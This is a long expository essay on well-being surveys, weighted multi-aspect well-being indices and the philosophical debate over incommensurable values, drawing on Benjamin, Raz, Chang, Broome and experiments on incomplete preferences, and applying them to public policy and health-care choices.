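Supporters of well-being surveys often point out that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. A woman may take the job that pays $140,000 because she expects it to make her happier, and find that it doesn't. This is a good reason to distrust some choices, but it can't explain the conflicts in the 2012 experiment, where people chose against their own predictions. To dismiss those choices as mistakes, we would have to think that people know what would make them happier but give it too little weight. Christopher Hsee, who studies decision-making, has proposed a theory of this kind, in which people who are trying to be rational pay too much attention to things they can easily count, such as salary.

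Some of the conflicting answers do look like mistakes. In one scenario, you are driving to a concert when you see a truck damage a parked car and leave, and stopping to report it may make you miss the show. In Denver, 12% expected to be happier if they stopped but would drive on, and 7% the reverse. The 12% seem to be giving in to temptation. In another scenario, students have won front-row tickets to a concert on the same night as a friend's birthday dinner that they promised to attend. Here 15% expected to be happier at the concert but would go to the dinner, and 7% the reverse. The students who chose the dinner seem to care about keeping a promise.

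When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any conflicts between their answers, only 7% said these were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. The other aspects of life still helped to explain the answers when the researchers asked people what they would *want* themselves to choose, which should reduce the influence of temptation. These results favour the view that people value things besides measured well-being, but people don't always recognise their own mistakes.

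In a better test, researchers would record what people expect, what they choose and how satisfied they are a few years later, then show the results to others facing the same choice. If the second group chose the more satisfying option, the first group's choices would look like mistakes. If the second group made the same choices as the first and didn't regret them later, that would be strong evidence that they valued something other than satisfaction.

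In a 2021 survey, Adler and colleagues asked 4,008 people in Britain and the United States to choose between a life high in well-being with poor physical health and one low in well-being with excellent health. A random half first read that many people with chronic illnesses or disabilities adapt and live fulfilling lives, which made them slightly more likely to choose well-being. Overall, people chose well-being about half the time.

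People in poor physical health were considerably more likely to choose well-being. They know what poor health is like, so this might suggest that healthy people overestimate how bad it is. But happier people were also more likely to choose well-being for themselves, and Adler and colleagues suggest that people prefer the kind of life they know. A short passage may be too little to change how someone imagines illness, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

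Even a perfect experiment would not settle what governments should promote. Dolan is inclined to think that people shouldn't care about anything that doesn't contribute to their happiness, and says his co-authors disagree. Benjamin and colleagues define well-being as what people would choose for themselves if they were fully informed, clear-headed and unbiased. This is close to an informed desire theory and has the same main difficulty, which is that someone can choose well without choosing what is best for himself, as the student who goes to the birthday dinner may be doing.

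According to surveys, women in the United States became less happy between 1972 and 2006, although their lives improved on many objective measures. In a pilot study, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to compare worlds with and without women's expanded political and economic freedoms. Students who chose the freedoms but expected to be less happy with them outnumbered those who did the reverse. If the first group is right to value freedom in this way, judging progress by happiness surveys alone could make a real improvement look like a decline.

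### An index of many aspects

Benjamin and colleagues worry that replacing national income with life satisfaction would swap one incomplete measure for another. They propose asking people about many aspects of their lives and combining the answers in an index, with weights based on the trade-offs people say they would make.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, model the index on statistics of consumption. Statisticians multiply the quantity of each good by its price and add up the results, because prices reflect how much buyers value a little more of each good. Nobody can buy a sense of purpose, so its weight has to come from a survey. For one person, the index is

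I = Σⱼ bⱼwⱼ

Here wⱼ is the person's level of aspect j, bⱼ is how much she values one more point of it, and Σⱼ means the sum over all aspects.

Suppose Ann's life has just two aspects, health and purpose, which she rates at 70 and 50 out of 100. To find her weights, we ask her to choose between small improvements. She would rather have 3 more points of health than 5 more of purpose, but she would rather have 7 more of purpose than 3 more of health. Further questions show that she is indifferent at 6. A point of health is therefore worth two points of purpose to her, and her index is

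I = (2 × health) + purpose

With health at 70, counted twice, and purpose at 50, her index starts at 2 × 70 + 50 = 190. A new job would lower her health to 67 and raise her purpose to 58, bringing the index to 2 × 67 + 58 = 192. By this measure she should take the job, even if she expects it to leave her life satisfaction unchanged.

The weights are reliable only for small changes. A more extreme job might lower her health to 55 and raise her purpose to 90. Her index would rise to 200, but each point of health may matter more to her when she has less of it, so she could still be worse off. If she prefers a balance of health and purpose to a lot of one and little of the other, any fall in the index means she is worse off, but a large rise doesn't prove she is better off. A single set of weights therefore can't rank all the possible lives of even one person, and to compare very different ones,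 researchers may have to ask about her trade-offs again at her new levels.

To test the method, Benjamin and colleagues listed 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. They used answers from about 4,600 Americans, each of whom made 30 choices between options that differed only in two to six of these aspects. An option might offer "somewhat higher" health but "slightly lower" freedom for the next four years.

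In choices about their own lives, people gave the most weight to the overall well-being of themselves and their families, followed by their families' happiness, their own health, and being a good person who lives by their values. Life satisfaction came eleventh, and how happy they felt came thirty-ninth. When people voted on imaginary national policies, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power came first, well above economic growth.

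Social status, power over others and fame came near the bottom, although status had helped explain what students chose in the earlier experiment. The researchers suspect that people reported the preferences they would like to have, and note that these may be a better guide to welfare than actual behaviour. Even if they are right, a government would still have to decide which kind of preference to satisfy, and it couldn't settle that from the survey.

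The first survey also described changes only as slight, moderate or large, so its weights can't simply be multiplied by people's answers from 0 to 100. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million choices involving 126 aspects from 3,358 online workers. They estimated how much people value a one-point increase in each aspect on a 0-to-100 scale, which is what an index needs, and compared the estimates with those from other methods. The index still has the problem that people use scales differently, now for every aspect instead of one.

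### Whose weights?

Ann's choices reveal that health matters twice as much to her as purpose, but not how much either matters to her compared with Ben. Suppose Ben has the opposite weights, so that a point of purpose is worth two points of health. Both work in a dusty factory that they love. If the government closes it, their health will rise by 4 points and their sense of purpose will fall by 4. To add up the effects on Ann and Ben, we need a common unit. Two obvious choices give opposite results:

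| Unit of the index | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point of purpose | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| One point of health | +2 | −4 | −2 |

Either unit represents Ann's and Ben's own trade-offs perfectly. If we instead make each person's weights add up to 1, the gain and the loss cancel out. We cannot find out which method is right by asking Ann and Ben more about what they want for themselves, because choosing a method means judging how to compare one person with another. Benjamin and colleagues leave that judgement to existing theories of social welfare.

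Giving everyone the average weights avoids choosing a unit but treats people as if they all wanted the same things. Health and purpose would count equally, and closing the factory would seem to make no difference to either Ann or Ben. The researchers pooled everyone's answers in their main estimates because each person answered too few questions, but they say governments should avoid pooling.

How much the weights differ between groups depends on the decision. For choices about people's own lives, different groups gave broadly similar weights, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between them. Some differences were still large, and life satisfaction, for example, ranked fifth among people with incomes above $50,000 and 41st among those with less. On national policy, the condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives, so an average of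 the two rankings would describe neither group.

### Counting something twice

The index also assumes that the list of aspects is complete and has no overlaps. If it includes both life satisfaction and feeling that your life is worthwhile, anything that contributes to both may count twice. Leaving one out avoids this but may lose whatever only that question measures. Benjamin and colleagues have considered more than 2,000 possible aspects since the first survey, and want to shorten the list without losing the important ones.

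One proposed test for overlap compares the value of two improvements taken separately with their value together. Suppose Ann would give up 3 points of health for a small rise in life satisfaction, and 2 points for a small rise in how worthwhile her life feels. If the two don't overlap, she should give up about 5 points for both. If she would give up only 4, the index would count one point's worth of improvement twice.

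The test only works if people understand the question as intended. When Ann considers a rise in life satisfaction alone, she has to know whether her life would also feel more worthwhile. Benjamin and colleagues have worked out the theory of the test but say researchers still need to develop wording that people interpret as the theory requires.

### When people can't choose

In the survey of 136 aspects, people had to say which option they preferred, even if only slightly. The researchers left out an "indifferent" answer to discourage people from using it to avoid thinking. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what such forced choices can hide when the aim is to learn what someone wants from an automated decision rule, such as one that decides who receives a kidney. In its model, a person has several priorities that can conflict, and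 each priority gives a complete ranking of the possible rules.

People can't express some priorities one choice at a time. Suppose a woman wants public projects shared fairly between the north and south of her region. Where she wants the next project depends on where the others go, so she can't express this priority by choosing between two isolated projects. Flanigan and Si prove that, for the most extreme priorities of this kind, comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the priority, even to researchers who suspect it exists. This is a bigger problem for surveys about public policy than for Ann's choices about her own health and purpose.

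Forced choices also hide the difference between indifference and conflict. Flanigan and Si use the example of a runaway trolley. If it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, you probably don't care which. If it will kill either your mother or a thousand strangers, you care enormously about both and may be unable to decide.

Flanigan and Si's model keeps the support for each option separate. Suppose your priorities give 0.45 units of support to saving your mother and 0.40 to saving the strangers, while the sandwich gets 0.05 and the bag gets 0. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a standard model that uses only differences treats them the same. Their model also uses the total, which is 0.85 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. It classifies a low total as indifference and a high total with a relatively small difference as conflict.

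Flanigan and Si then simulated people who resolved conflicts in ways that depart from the standard model, such as choosing at random or always following one priority. This made the estimates of what people wanted much worse on some measures and slightly worse on others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, learning their preferences accurately took considerably fewer questions. Simulations can't show how often real people feel this kind of conflict, or whether they would report it reliably. Flanigan and Si still see a place for pairwise comparisons, but suggest also asking people directly about their priorities.

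A survey for the well-being index could let people say that they are indifferent or can't decide, but it might then produce a range of weights instead of one. Suppose Ann can't decide between 3 points of health and anything from 4 to 9 points of purpose. A point of health could then be worth as little as 1.3 points of purpose or as much as 3. The job that lowers her health by 3 points and raises her purpose by 8 would raise her index by 4 at the lowest weight and lower it by 1 at the highest, so she can no longer use the index to decide whether to take it. Her indecision might disappear if she thought about it longer, or the two jobs might be incommensurable for her. Researchers try to test for incommensurability in experiments on incomplete preferences.

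## Are some goods incommensurable?

If health and purpose can be incommensurable for Ann, then the goods that governments choose between, such as longer lives and fairer shares, may be incommensurable too. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether any goods are incommensurable.

### A common unit and a ranking

"Incommensurable" first meant lacking a common measure. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of the diagonal of a square whose sides are 1 unit long. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) points out that this was not a true example, because both lengths can be placed on the scale of real numbers. She uses "incommensurable" for values that have no common unit, and "incomparable" for things that cannot be ranked at all. Other philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they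 are not equally good. The difference is important because a maximand requires a ranking of the options but not a common unit.

Suppose a council has no common unit for its projects but still ranks a flood barrier first, then a clinic, a library and a bandstand. It can number them 4, 3, 2 and 1 and choose the project with the highest number. This works for any complete ordering of a finite list of options, even if the council thinks that saving one more life matters more than any number of library visits. The council can then rank projects by the lives they save and use library visits only to break ties, which requires no rate of exchange between lives and visits.

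The lack of a common unit is still inconvenient. The numbers from 4 to 1 don't show whether the barrier is better than the clinic and the library together, so a council that can afford several projects has to rank whole packages. WELLBYs and pounds avoid this problem because officials can add them up. Aristotle denied that money could measure every value but suggested that it might do well enough for practical purposes.

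But if neither the barrier nor the clinic is better and they are not equally good, no numbering is correct. Any numbers the council chooses will imply that the barrier is better than the clinic, worse than it, or equally good, and all three are false.

### The small improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options are incommensurable comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, although others had used similar reasoning about preferences since the 1950s. Raz imagines someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

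1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The same legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the original careers are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

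Step 4 is hard to deny. If two parcels weigh exactly the same, adding a stamp to one makes it heavier. Likewise, if the careers were equally good, a raise of ten dollars a year should make law the better choice, but few people facing that choice would think it did.

In *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, Herlitz (2025) applies the argument to health care. Curing one headache is worse than saving a life. Unless a life outweighs any number of headaches, curing enough of them is better. There should be some number in between, say ten million, at which neither is better. If the two options are then equally good, curing ten million headaches and saving a dollar is better than saving a life. If the extra dollar would not make curing the headaches better, the two options are incommensurable. The argument also applies to a planner who cares about both the total amount of health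 and how equally people share it. When one plan produces more health and another spreads it more equally, it is hard to believe that curing one more headache would always settle which plan is better.

Someone could resist the argument in the health case in two ways. She could insist that no number of headaches outweighs a life, but a health service that followed this rule could never treat a headache while the money could save anybody. Or she could say that one side is better at every number, so that a single extra headache takes us from too few to outweigh a life to more than enough. This is consistent, but no easier to believe than the claim about the dollar.

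### Ignorance and vagueness

Perhaps one career is better and we just don't know which. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) takes this possibility seriously, because the argument is most convincing for very different options, which are also the ones people find hardest to compare. The main difficulty is to say what we are ignorant of. Someone might know everything about the salaries, the hours and the concerts and still not know which career is better. She must then be ignorant of how much each of these things matters, and there would have to be an exact truth about this that nobody has any idea how to discover.

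Others think the comparison is vague, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Law is better on one reasonable way of weighing money against music, and music is better on another. It is then neither true nor false that law is better, which undermines step 1's claim that it is false. It can still be true that either one career is better or they are equally good, because this holds on every reasonable way of making "better" precise. A small raise leaves the comparison as vague as before. Espinoza (2008) concludes in *The small improvement argument* that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

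Chang objects that hard comparisons don't feel like borderline cases. We can settle whether the man is bald by deciding to call him bald, but we can't make law the better career by deciding to use "better" differently. People who disagree about the careers also seem to disagree about something real. This is a reasonable point about baldness, but it doesn't apply to every vague word. People also argue seriously over borderline cases of cruelty, and they don't think they can settle the matter by choosing how to use the word.

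The philosopher John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. He holds that the principle applies to every comparative, including "heavier" and "balder".

Suppose the musical career is definitely incommensurable with a legal career paying £60,000 a year, and definitely worse than the same legal career paying £200,000. There is probably no exact salary at which law becomes better, so at £100,000, say, it is neither true nor false that law is better. Music is not better than law at £60,000, so it can't be better than the same career at £100,000. It is therefore false that music is better and not false that law is better. By the collapsing principle, law at £100,000 is better than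 music, which contradicts the claim that this is neither true nor false. Broome concludes that we must give up incommensurability, since comparisons of value are obviously vague.

The weak point is the collapsing principle. Rabinowicz describes a counterexample by Erik Carlson, in which two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are identical except that Alf has rhetorical skill. This skill doesn't make anyone a worse philosopher, but it is unclear whether it makes anyone a better one. So Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is unclear whether Alf is better than Beth, yet the principle implies that he definitely is. Broome replies that it can't be indeterminate whether a feature adds to something's value.

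That reply does not answer another counterexample, in *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022), because this one concerns weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and at this moment it is neither true nor false that the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is not false that the statue is heavier, so by the collapsing principle the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Only some of the crown would then be part of the statue, which is absurd. The comparison of the two careers may still be vague, but Broome has not shown that it must be.

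### Is there a fourth relation?

Raz thinks two careers are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang thinks this overlooks a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. Chang (1997) argues in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that no two valuable things are ever incomparable.

Chang's chaining argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable.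 Mozart must therefore also be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up the series to Michelangelo. Since he is not better, worse or equal, Chang concludes that he and Michelangelo are on a par.

But similar reasoning can prove almost anything. It would show that a man can lose all his hair without going bald, because losing one hair doesn't make a man bald. Mozart is more creative than the bad sculptor but not more creative than Michelangelo, so somewhere in the series a small change ends his superiority. Chang needs to explain why a small change can end superiority but not comparability.

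Rabinowicz makes parity less mysterious by defining it in terms of what people may prefer. One thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. He adds an improved Mozart, who lived longer and wrote another Requiem, and supposes that only three rankings are permissible:

| Permissible ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
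| A | Improved Mozart | Mozart | Michelangelo |
| B | Michelangelo | Improved Mozart | Mozart |
| C | Improved Mozart | Mozart and Michelangelo (tied) | |

The improved Mozart is above the real one in every ranking, so he is better. Michelangelo is above both Mozarts in one ranking and below both in another, so he is on a par with each of them, as in the small improvement argument. In this model, two things are incomparable only if we ought neither to prefer one of them nor to be indifferent. Rabinowicz suggests that this may be true of a parent who has to choose which of two children to save. There are four possible attitudes to any pair: preferring one, preferring the other, being indifferent, and having no settled attitude. At least one must be permissible, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes, so there may be more relations than parity and the three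 familiar ones.

Dorr and colleagues object that Rabinowicz's definitions don't fit together. Perhaps we ought to either prefer x to y or be indifferent between them, but neither attitude in particular is required. On his account, x would then be at least as good as y, and y would not be at least as good as x, but x would still not be better than y.

James Griffin and Derek Parfit describe such pairs as roughly equal. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First Poet, but neither poet is better or worse than the Novelist. Parfit thinks the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", rather than a result of vague words or missing information.

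It isn't clear how rough equality differs from parity. In everyday speech, "roughly equal" suggests that the difference is small or that the choice hardly matters, but choosing a career matters a great deal. Chang takes rough equality to mean that one writer is in fact better, though nobody can say by how much. In that case the writers do have a ranking, and we lack only a unit for measuring the difference between them.

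### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues believe that nothing is incommensurable. They defend a general principle about comparative words such as "better", "healthier" and "funnier": if two things can each enter into such a comparison, then one is at least as good, healthy or funny as the other. The condition excludes cases such as comparing the height of the square root of two with that of the Eiffel Tower, since a number has no height.

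Dorr and colleagues draw part of their evidence against incommensurability from how people ordinarily reason. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the papers were incommensurable, it would be true that Taylor's isn't as good and false that Kyle's is better. Opponents might say that people overlook incommensurability because it is rare. Dorr and colleagues reply that we don't usually mistake a reliable generalisation for a valid inference. For example, most food is not pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food" implies "this is not a pecan pie".

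Another of their arguments starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. In a series of musical careers that differ only in pay, going down in ten-dollar steps from a good career to one that isn't good, there must be a good career next to one that isn't. If the small improvement argument works in general, some legal career should be incommensurable with both of these. But that can't be so, because if the legal career is good, it is better than the worse-paid musical career, and if it isn't good, the better-paid musical career is better than it.

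A defender of incommensurability could say that it never extends across the line between good and not good. But the same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so she would need many such lines, and nothing in the original example of the two careers suggests they exist. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to the arguments from this principle and defends the possibility of incomparability. One way to doubt the principle is to suppose that a good career is one that is better than a particular ordinary career. A musical career might be better than the ordinary one, and so good, while a legal career is incommensurable with the ordinary one, and so not good. It doesn't follow that the musical career is better than the legal one. Dorr and colleagues would answer that a good career is obviously better than one that isn't, and this does sound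 obvious.

They attribute the small improvement argument to vagueness. They note that philosophers who use it rarely say outright that neither option is better, and instead say that there are no precise truths or that we may not be able to decide. They also think the argument proves too much, because a hiring committee can say that two candidates have equally good CVs without believing that one more term of teaching experience would have put either ahead.

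Even if they are right, this does little to help an official allocate a budget. On their view, either the barrier or the clinic is at least as good as the other, but it may be vague which. A government could still choose one reasonable way of making "better" precise and maximise accordingly. If we struggle to compare options only because we lack knowledge, a correct maximand may exist, though nobody knows what it is. If the options are incomparable, on a par or imprecisely equal in Parfit's sense, there is no correct maximand.

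### Many values, or one

Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, does not entail incommensurability, though some people think it does. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, a famous pluralist, called such values "incommensurable", but he meant that we can't fully achieve them together. For example, justice may require punishing someone whom mercy would spare. We then have to give something up, but one choice may still be better.

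A pluralist can rank many options. The government that counted each point of liberty twice had two values and could still rank every option. Even without fixed weights, a pluralist can judge that a plan that saves a thousand lives and closes one playground is better than a plan that does neither. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend the principle that one option is better overall than another if it is better in one dimension and at least as good in all the others, so pluralists can always reject dominated options.

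It also helps to compare particular options instead of values in the abstract. Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working twenty hours a day, but who works sixteen and sometimes has a fine meal. Human life seems more important than good food, yet the doctor has not misjudged its value, because a good life contains more than one kind of thing. Regret does not prove that options are incommensurable either. Griffin observes that we can miss what we gave up even when we chose the better option. Someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still be sorry not to have the chocolate.

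Having only one value does not guarantee a ranking either. A hedonist may have to compare the sudden pleasure of good news with the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach. Parfit thought that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, there is no precise truth about which is worse. If he is right, even a government that wanted only to reduce pain might be unable to rank treatments for migraine against treatments for chronic backache, so making well-being the single objective would not rule out incommensurability.

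### Goods that depend on refusing to compare

Raz also makes an argument about relationships. Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks part of being a companion to someone is believing that companionship and money are incommensurable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he does not think companionship is worth more. If it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Raz thinks people who would weigh one against the other may have fulfilling lives, but they are not capable of companionship.

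Chang replies that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. She also points out that if friendship and money were incomparable, neither would rank above the other. Yet someone who would never sell a friendship might gladly give up money to have one. This looks like a strong preference for friendship, at least until the sum becomes enormous. Chang calls it "emphatic comparability". Raz could answer that paying for a train to visit a friend is not buying the friendship. This shows that we have to describe the trade carefully, but it does not remove the asymmetry.

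The argument also has less force for a government than for a spouse. When a ministry decides how much to spend on parental leave, it weighs time with children against other uses of the money, but parents' relationships with their children don't depend on the ministry refusing to make that comparison. The argument might still apply to goods that depend on how the state treats people. A government that would sell some citizens' right to vote for a high enough price arguably does not regard them as equals.

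The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that comparing the overall value of two goods makes sense only if it serves a practical purpose. Ranking every work of art ever made would be boring and pointless. On a free Sunday, it is better to follow your mood than to calculate. And if you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would think about what you owe to each of them, not which is worth more. When a comparison has no practical purpose, Anderson thinks it is neither true nor false that one good is better than the other.

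Chang replies that we sometimes have to compare such goods, that we should follow our moods in only a few cases, and that goods can be comparable even if they share no property. Her first reply is especially strong in public policy. A museum that can afford to restore only one of two paintings has a reason to compare them, even if it would be silly to rank all art. Finance ministries face such choices every year. Anderson's example of the mother is harder to answer, because officials also have obligations, such as a promise to compensate flood victims, and may have to ask what they owe people before asking what would do the most good.

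### Representing an incomplete ranking

A function u that gives each option a real number represents a ranking if x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). No single function can represent an incomplete ranking, because any two numbers can be compared. But a set of functions can, as in Danan and colleagues' version of Harsanyi's theorem. If U is the set, then

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

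If the functions disagree about which option is better, the options are incommensurable. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) traces this approach to economist Robert Aumann's 1962 paper on utility theory without completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), among others, extended Aumann's work.

Two technologies from Herlitz's article make a simple example. Technology P improves patients' quality of life a little and gives them ten more years. Technology Q improves it more but gives them only eight. A worse version of Q gives them seven. One function simply adds up the QALYs, and another, invented for this example, counts those from longer life twice:

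| Technology | QALYs from better quality of life | QALYs from longer life | Plain total | Total with longer life counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Worse version of Q | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |

Both functions rank P and Q above the worse version of Q, but they rank P and Q differently relative to each other. If both functions are acceptable, P and Q are incommensurable. Suppose researchers improve Q so that it gives patients 8.1 extra years. Its totals become 12.1 and 20.2, and the functions still rank P and Q differently, as we would expect from the small improvement argument. If Q gave nine extra years, its totals would be 13 and 22, and both functions would rank it above P. Incommensurable options can therefore become comparable if one improves enough.

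The plain total of QALYs gives the right answer whenever the two functions agree. But it also ranks Q above P, which the full set of functions does not support. An official who looks only at the plain total can't tell which of its rankings the full set supports and which depend on the choice of function.

Several explanations of incommensurability are compatible with representing a ranking by a set of functions. The functions could be reasonable ways of making a vague word precise, or they could be the permissible preferences, as in Rabinowicz's model.

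### Do people have incomplete preferences?

Economists test whether people can rank their options by letting them say when they can't. Nielsen and Rigotti ran online experiments with more than 1,300 people, and their main results come from 639 of them. Participants compared gambles on whether an online dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. In each of 50 comparisons, people could rank one gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know how to rank them. The researchers used every answer except "don't know" to estimate each person's preferences, and based some of the bonus payments on these estimates. Leaving out the "don't knows" gave people a reason to choose that answer when they were unsure.

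About 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but it made up only about 3% of all answers. Even the person who said it most often did so 17 times out of 50. When the gambles were more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people said it at least once.

Each person also made the same comparisons in a version that forced them to choose. People contradicted themselves more often in this version, for example by ranking one gamble above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. And 95% of people reversed at least one clear preference between the two versions. Reversals can be careless mistakes, but they were most common in the comparisons where other people most often said "don't know". This suggests that many people have gaps in their preferences without realising it.

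Someone might be unable to rank two gambles because she doesn't know how likely a verb is, or because she doesn't know how much risk she wants to take. Uncertainty about the odds had little to do with the "don't know" answers. Of the people who were sure of the probability, 36% still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the researchers told a new group the exact probability, about the same share said "don't know" as in the main experiment, so more information about the odds would not have helped most of the people who gave that answer.

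Other experiments found broadly similar results. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants could put off a decision. Most of those who sometimes did so fitted a model of consistent but incomplete preferences better than a model of standard rational choice. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) found that when people's choices conflicted with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, even flexible models with complete preferences often could not explain those choices.

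People can also hesitate because they are indifferent between the options. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 people saw 50 menus of consumer goods and could choose several items from each. Most came close to maximising a single utility function, and were usually indifferent between the two goods in more than three pairs.

These experiments are about preferences, so they can't prove that the options themselves are incommensurable. A person may fail to rank two gambles even though one is better for her, or rank two careers when neither is better. But the experiments are relevant to the surveys that economists use to weigh one aspect of well-being against another. Nielsen and Rigotti think that forcing people to choose does little harm when the options are simple gambles. Choices between public policies are much more complicated, and a survey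 that forces people to choose between them may record many preferences that they don't have.

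## How can anyone choose rationally between incommensurable options?

A council that can afford either a flood barrier or a clinic has to choose between them even if it can't rank them, because leaving the money unspent gives the town neither. On one common view of rational choice, we can justify choosing an option only if it is optimal, meaning at least as good as every alternative. If the barrier and the clinic are incommensurable, neither is optimal, so on this view the council can't justify building either.

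Amartya Sen proposes a weaker standard, which requires only that no alternative is better than the chosen option. Such an option is maximal. The barrier and the clinic are both maximal, so the council may build either. Sen calls this approach "maximization", which is confusing because it doesn't require a quantity to maximize. At least one option is maximal as long as the list of options is finite and "better than" never runs in a circle.

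The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement about whether this is enough. Raz thinks it is, because someone with good reasons for each option acts on a reason whichever she chooses. Chang thinks we can justify a choice between options on a par, but not between incomparable options. Since she also thinks valuable things are always comparable, her view and Sen's rarely lead to different decisions.

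### Two medical technologies

Herlitz compares the two standards using the technologies P and Q. P gives patients 1.6 QALYs of better quality and ten more years of life, while Q gives them 4 QALYs of better quality and eight more years. Q is optimal for a planner who adds up QALYs. Another planner keeps the two benefits separate, writing P as (1.6, 10) and Q as (4, 8), and calls one technology better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Both planners also consider the worse version of Q, which gives seven extra years.

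| Comparison | Total QALYs | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Q is better, by 12 to 11.6 | Neither is better |
| Q and the worse version of Q | Q is better, by 12 to 11 | Q is better |
| P and the worse version of Q | P is better, by 11.6 to 11 | Neither is better |

If P, Q and the worse version of Q all cost the same, both planners reject the worse version, and the second planner may choose either P or Q. If Q is unavailable, the second planner may choose the worse version over P, but the first would still reject it.

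Vectors alone leave too many options unranked. A technology described by (1.5, 30) would give patients 22 more years than Q but 2.5 fewer QALYs of quality, and hardly anyone would find the choice difficult. A planner can rank the two if she accepts a range of weights for the benefits. Sen's standard is therefore only as useful as the partial ranking behind it.

Some health services fund any treatment that is effective enough for its price, rather than looking for the best one. Herlitz suggests that such a service could fund a medicine if, for every $30,000, it gives patients either one more year of life or 1.5 QALYs from better quality of life. Under this rule, the service would fund a medicine that gives one extra year and nothing else, but reject one that gives 0.9 years and 1.4 QALYs from better quality. To avoid this, the service would have to say how much of one benefit makes up for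 a shortfall in the other, which again requires weights.

### Going round in a circle

Sen's standard can permit a series of choices that leaves the chooser worse off. Suppose a hospital uses P and can exchange technologies for free but has to pay for upgrades.

1. It exchanges P for the worse version of Q, since neither is better.
2. It pays £10,000 to upgrade to the ordinary version of Q, which it considers well worth the money.
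3. It exchanges Q for P, since neither is better.

The hospital now has what it started with, minus £10,000, and it could repeat the cycle. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a person with the same pattern of preferences who loses ten cents each cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues, partly from examples like this, that rational people must have complete preferences.

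But nothing forces the hospital to make the exchanges in steps 1 and 3, whereas someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A sees every trade round the circle as an improvement. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

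The hospital could also treat the whole series as one plan. Ending up with P and £10,000 less is worse than keeping P, so the plan isn't maximal. The hospital could refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up, which would rule out step 3. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan when you would now prefer to abandon it. His argument is a serious objection to plans that require people to choose something they consider worse, but it has less force here because the hospital can refuse the last exchange and keep Q, which it doesn't consider worse than P. The hospital would need to remember what it gave up, which may be difficult if its managers change every few years.

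John Broome argues that when you choose a legal career over a musical one, you also reject every musical career worse than that one. You can later change your mind and take up a worse musical career, provided you repudiate your earlier choice. Broome doesn't think it is always irrational to end up worse off than you could have been, but he is puzzled by someone who endorses both decisions at once. On this account the hospital may not be irrational, but it has still lost the £10,000. Similarly, a new government that repudiates its predecessor's choices may be rational, but taxpayers still bear the cost of each reversal.

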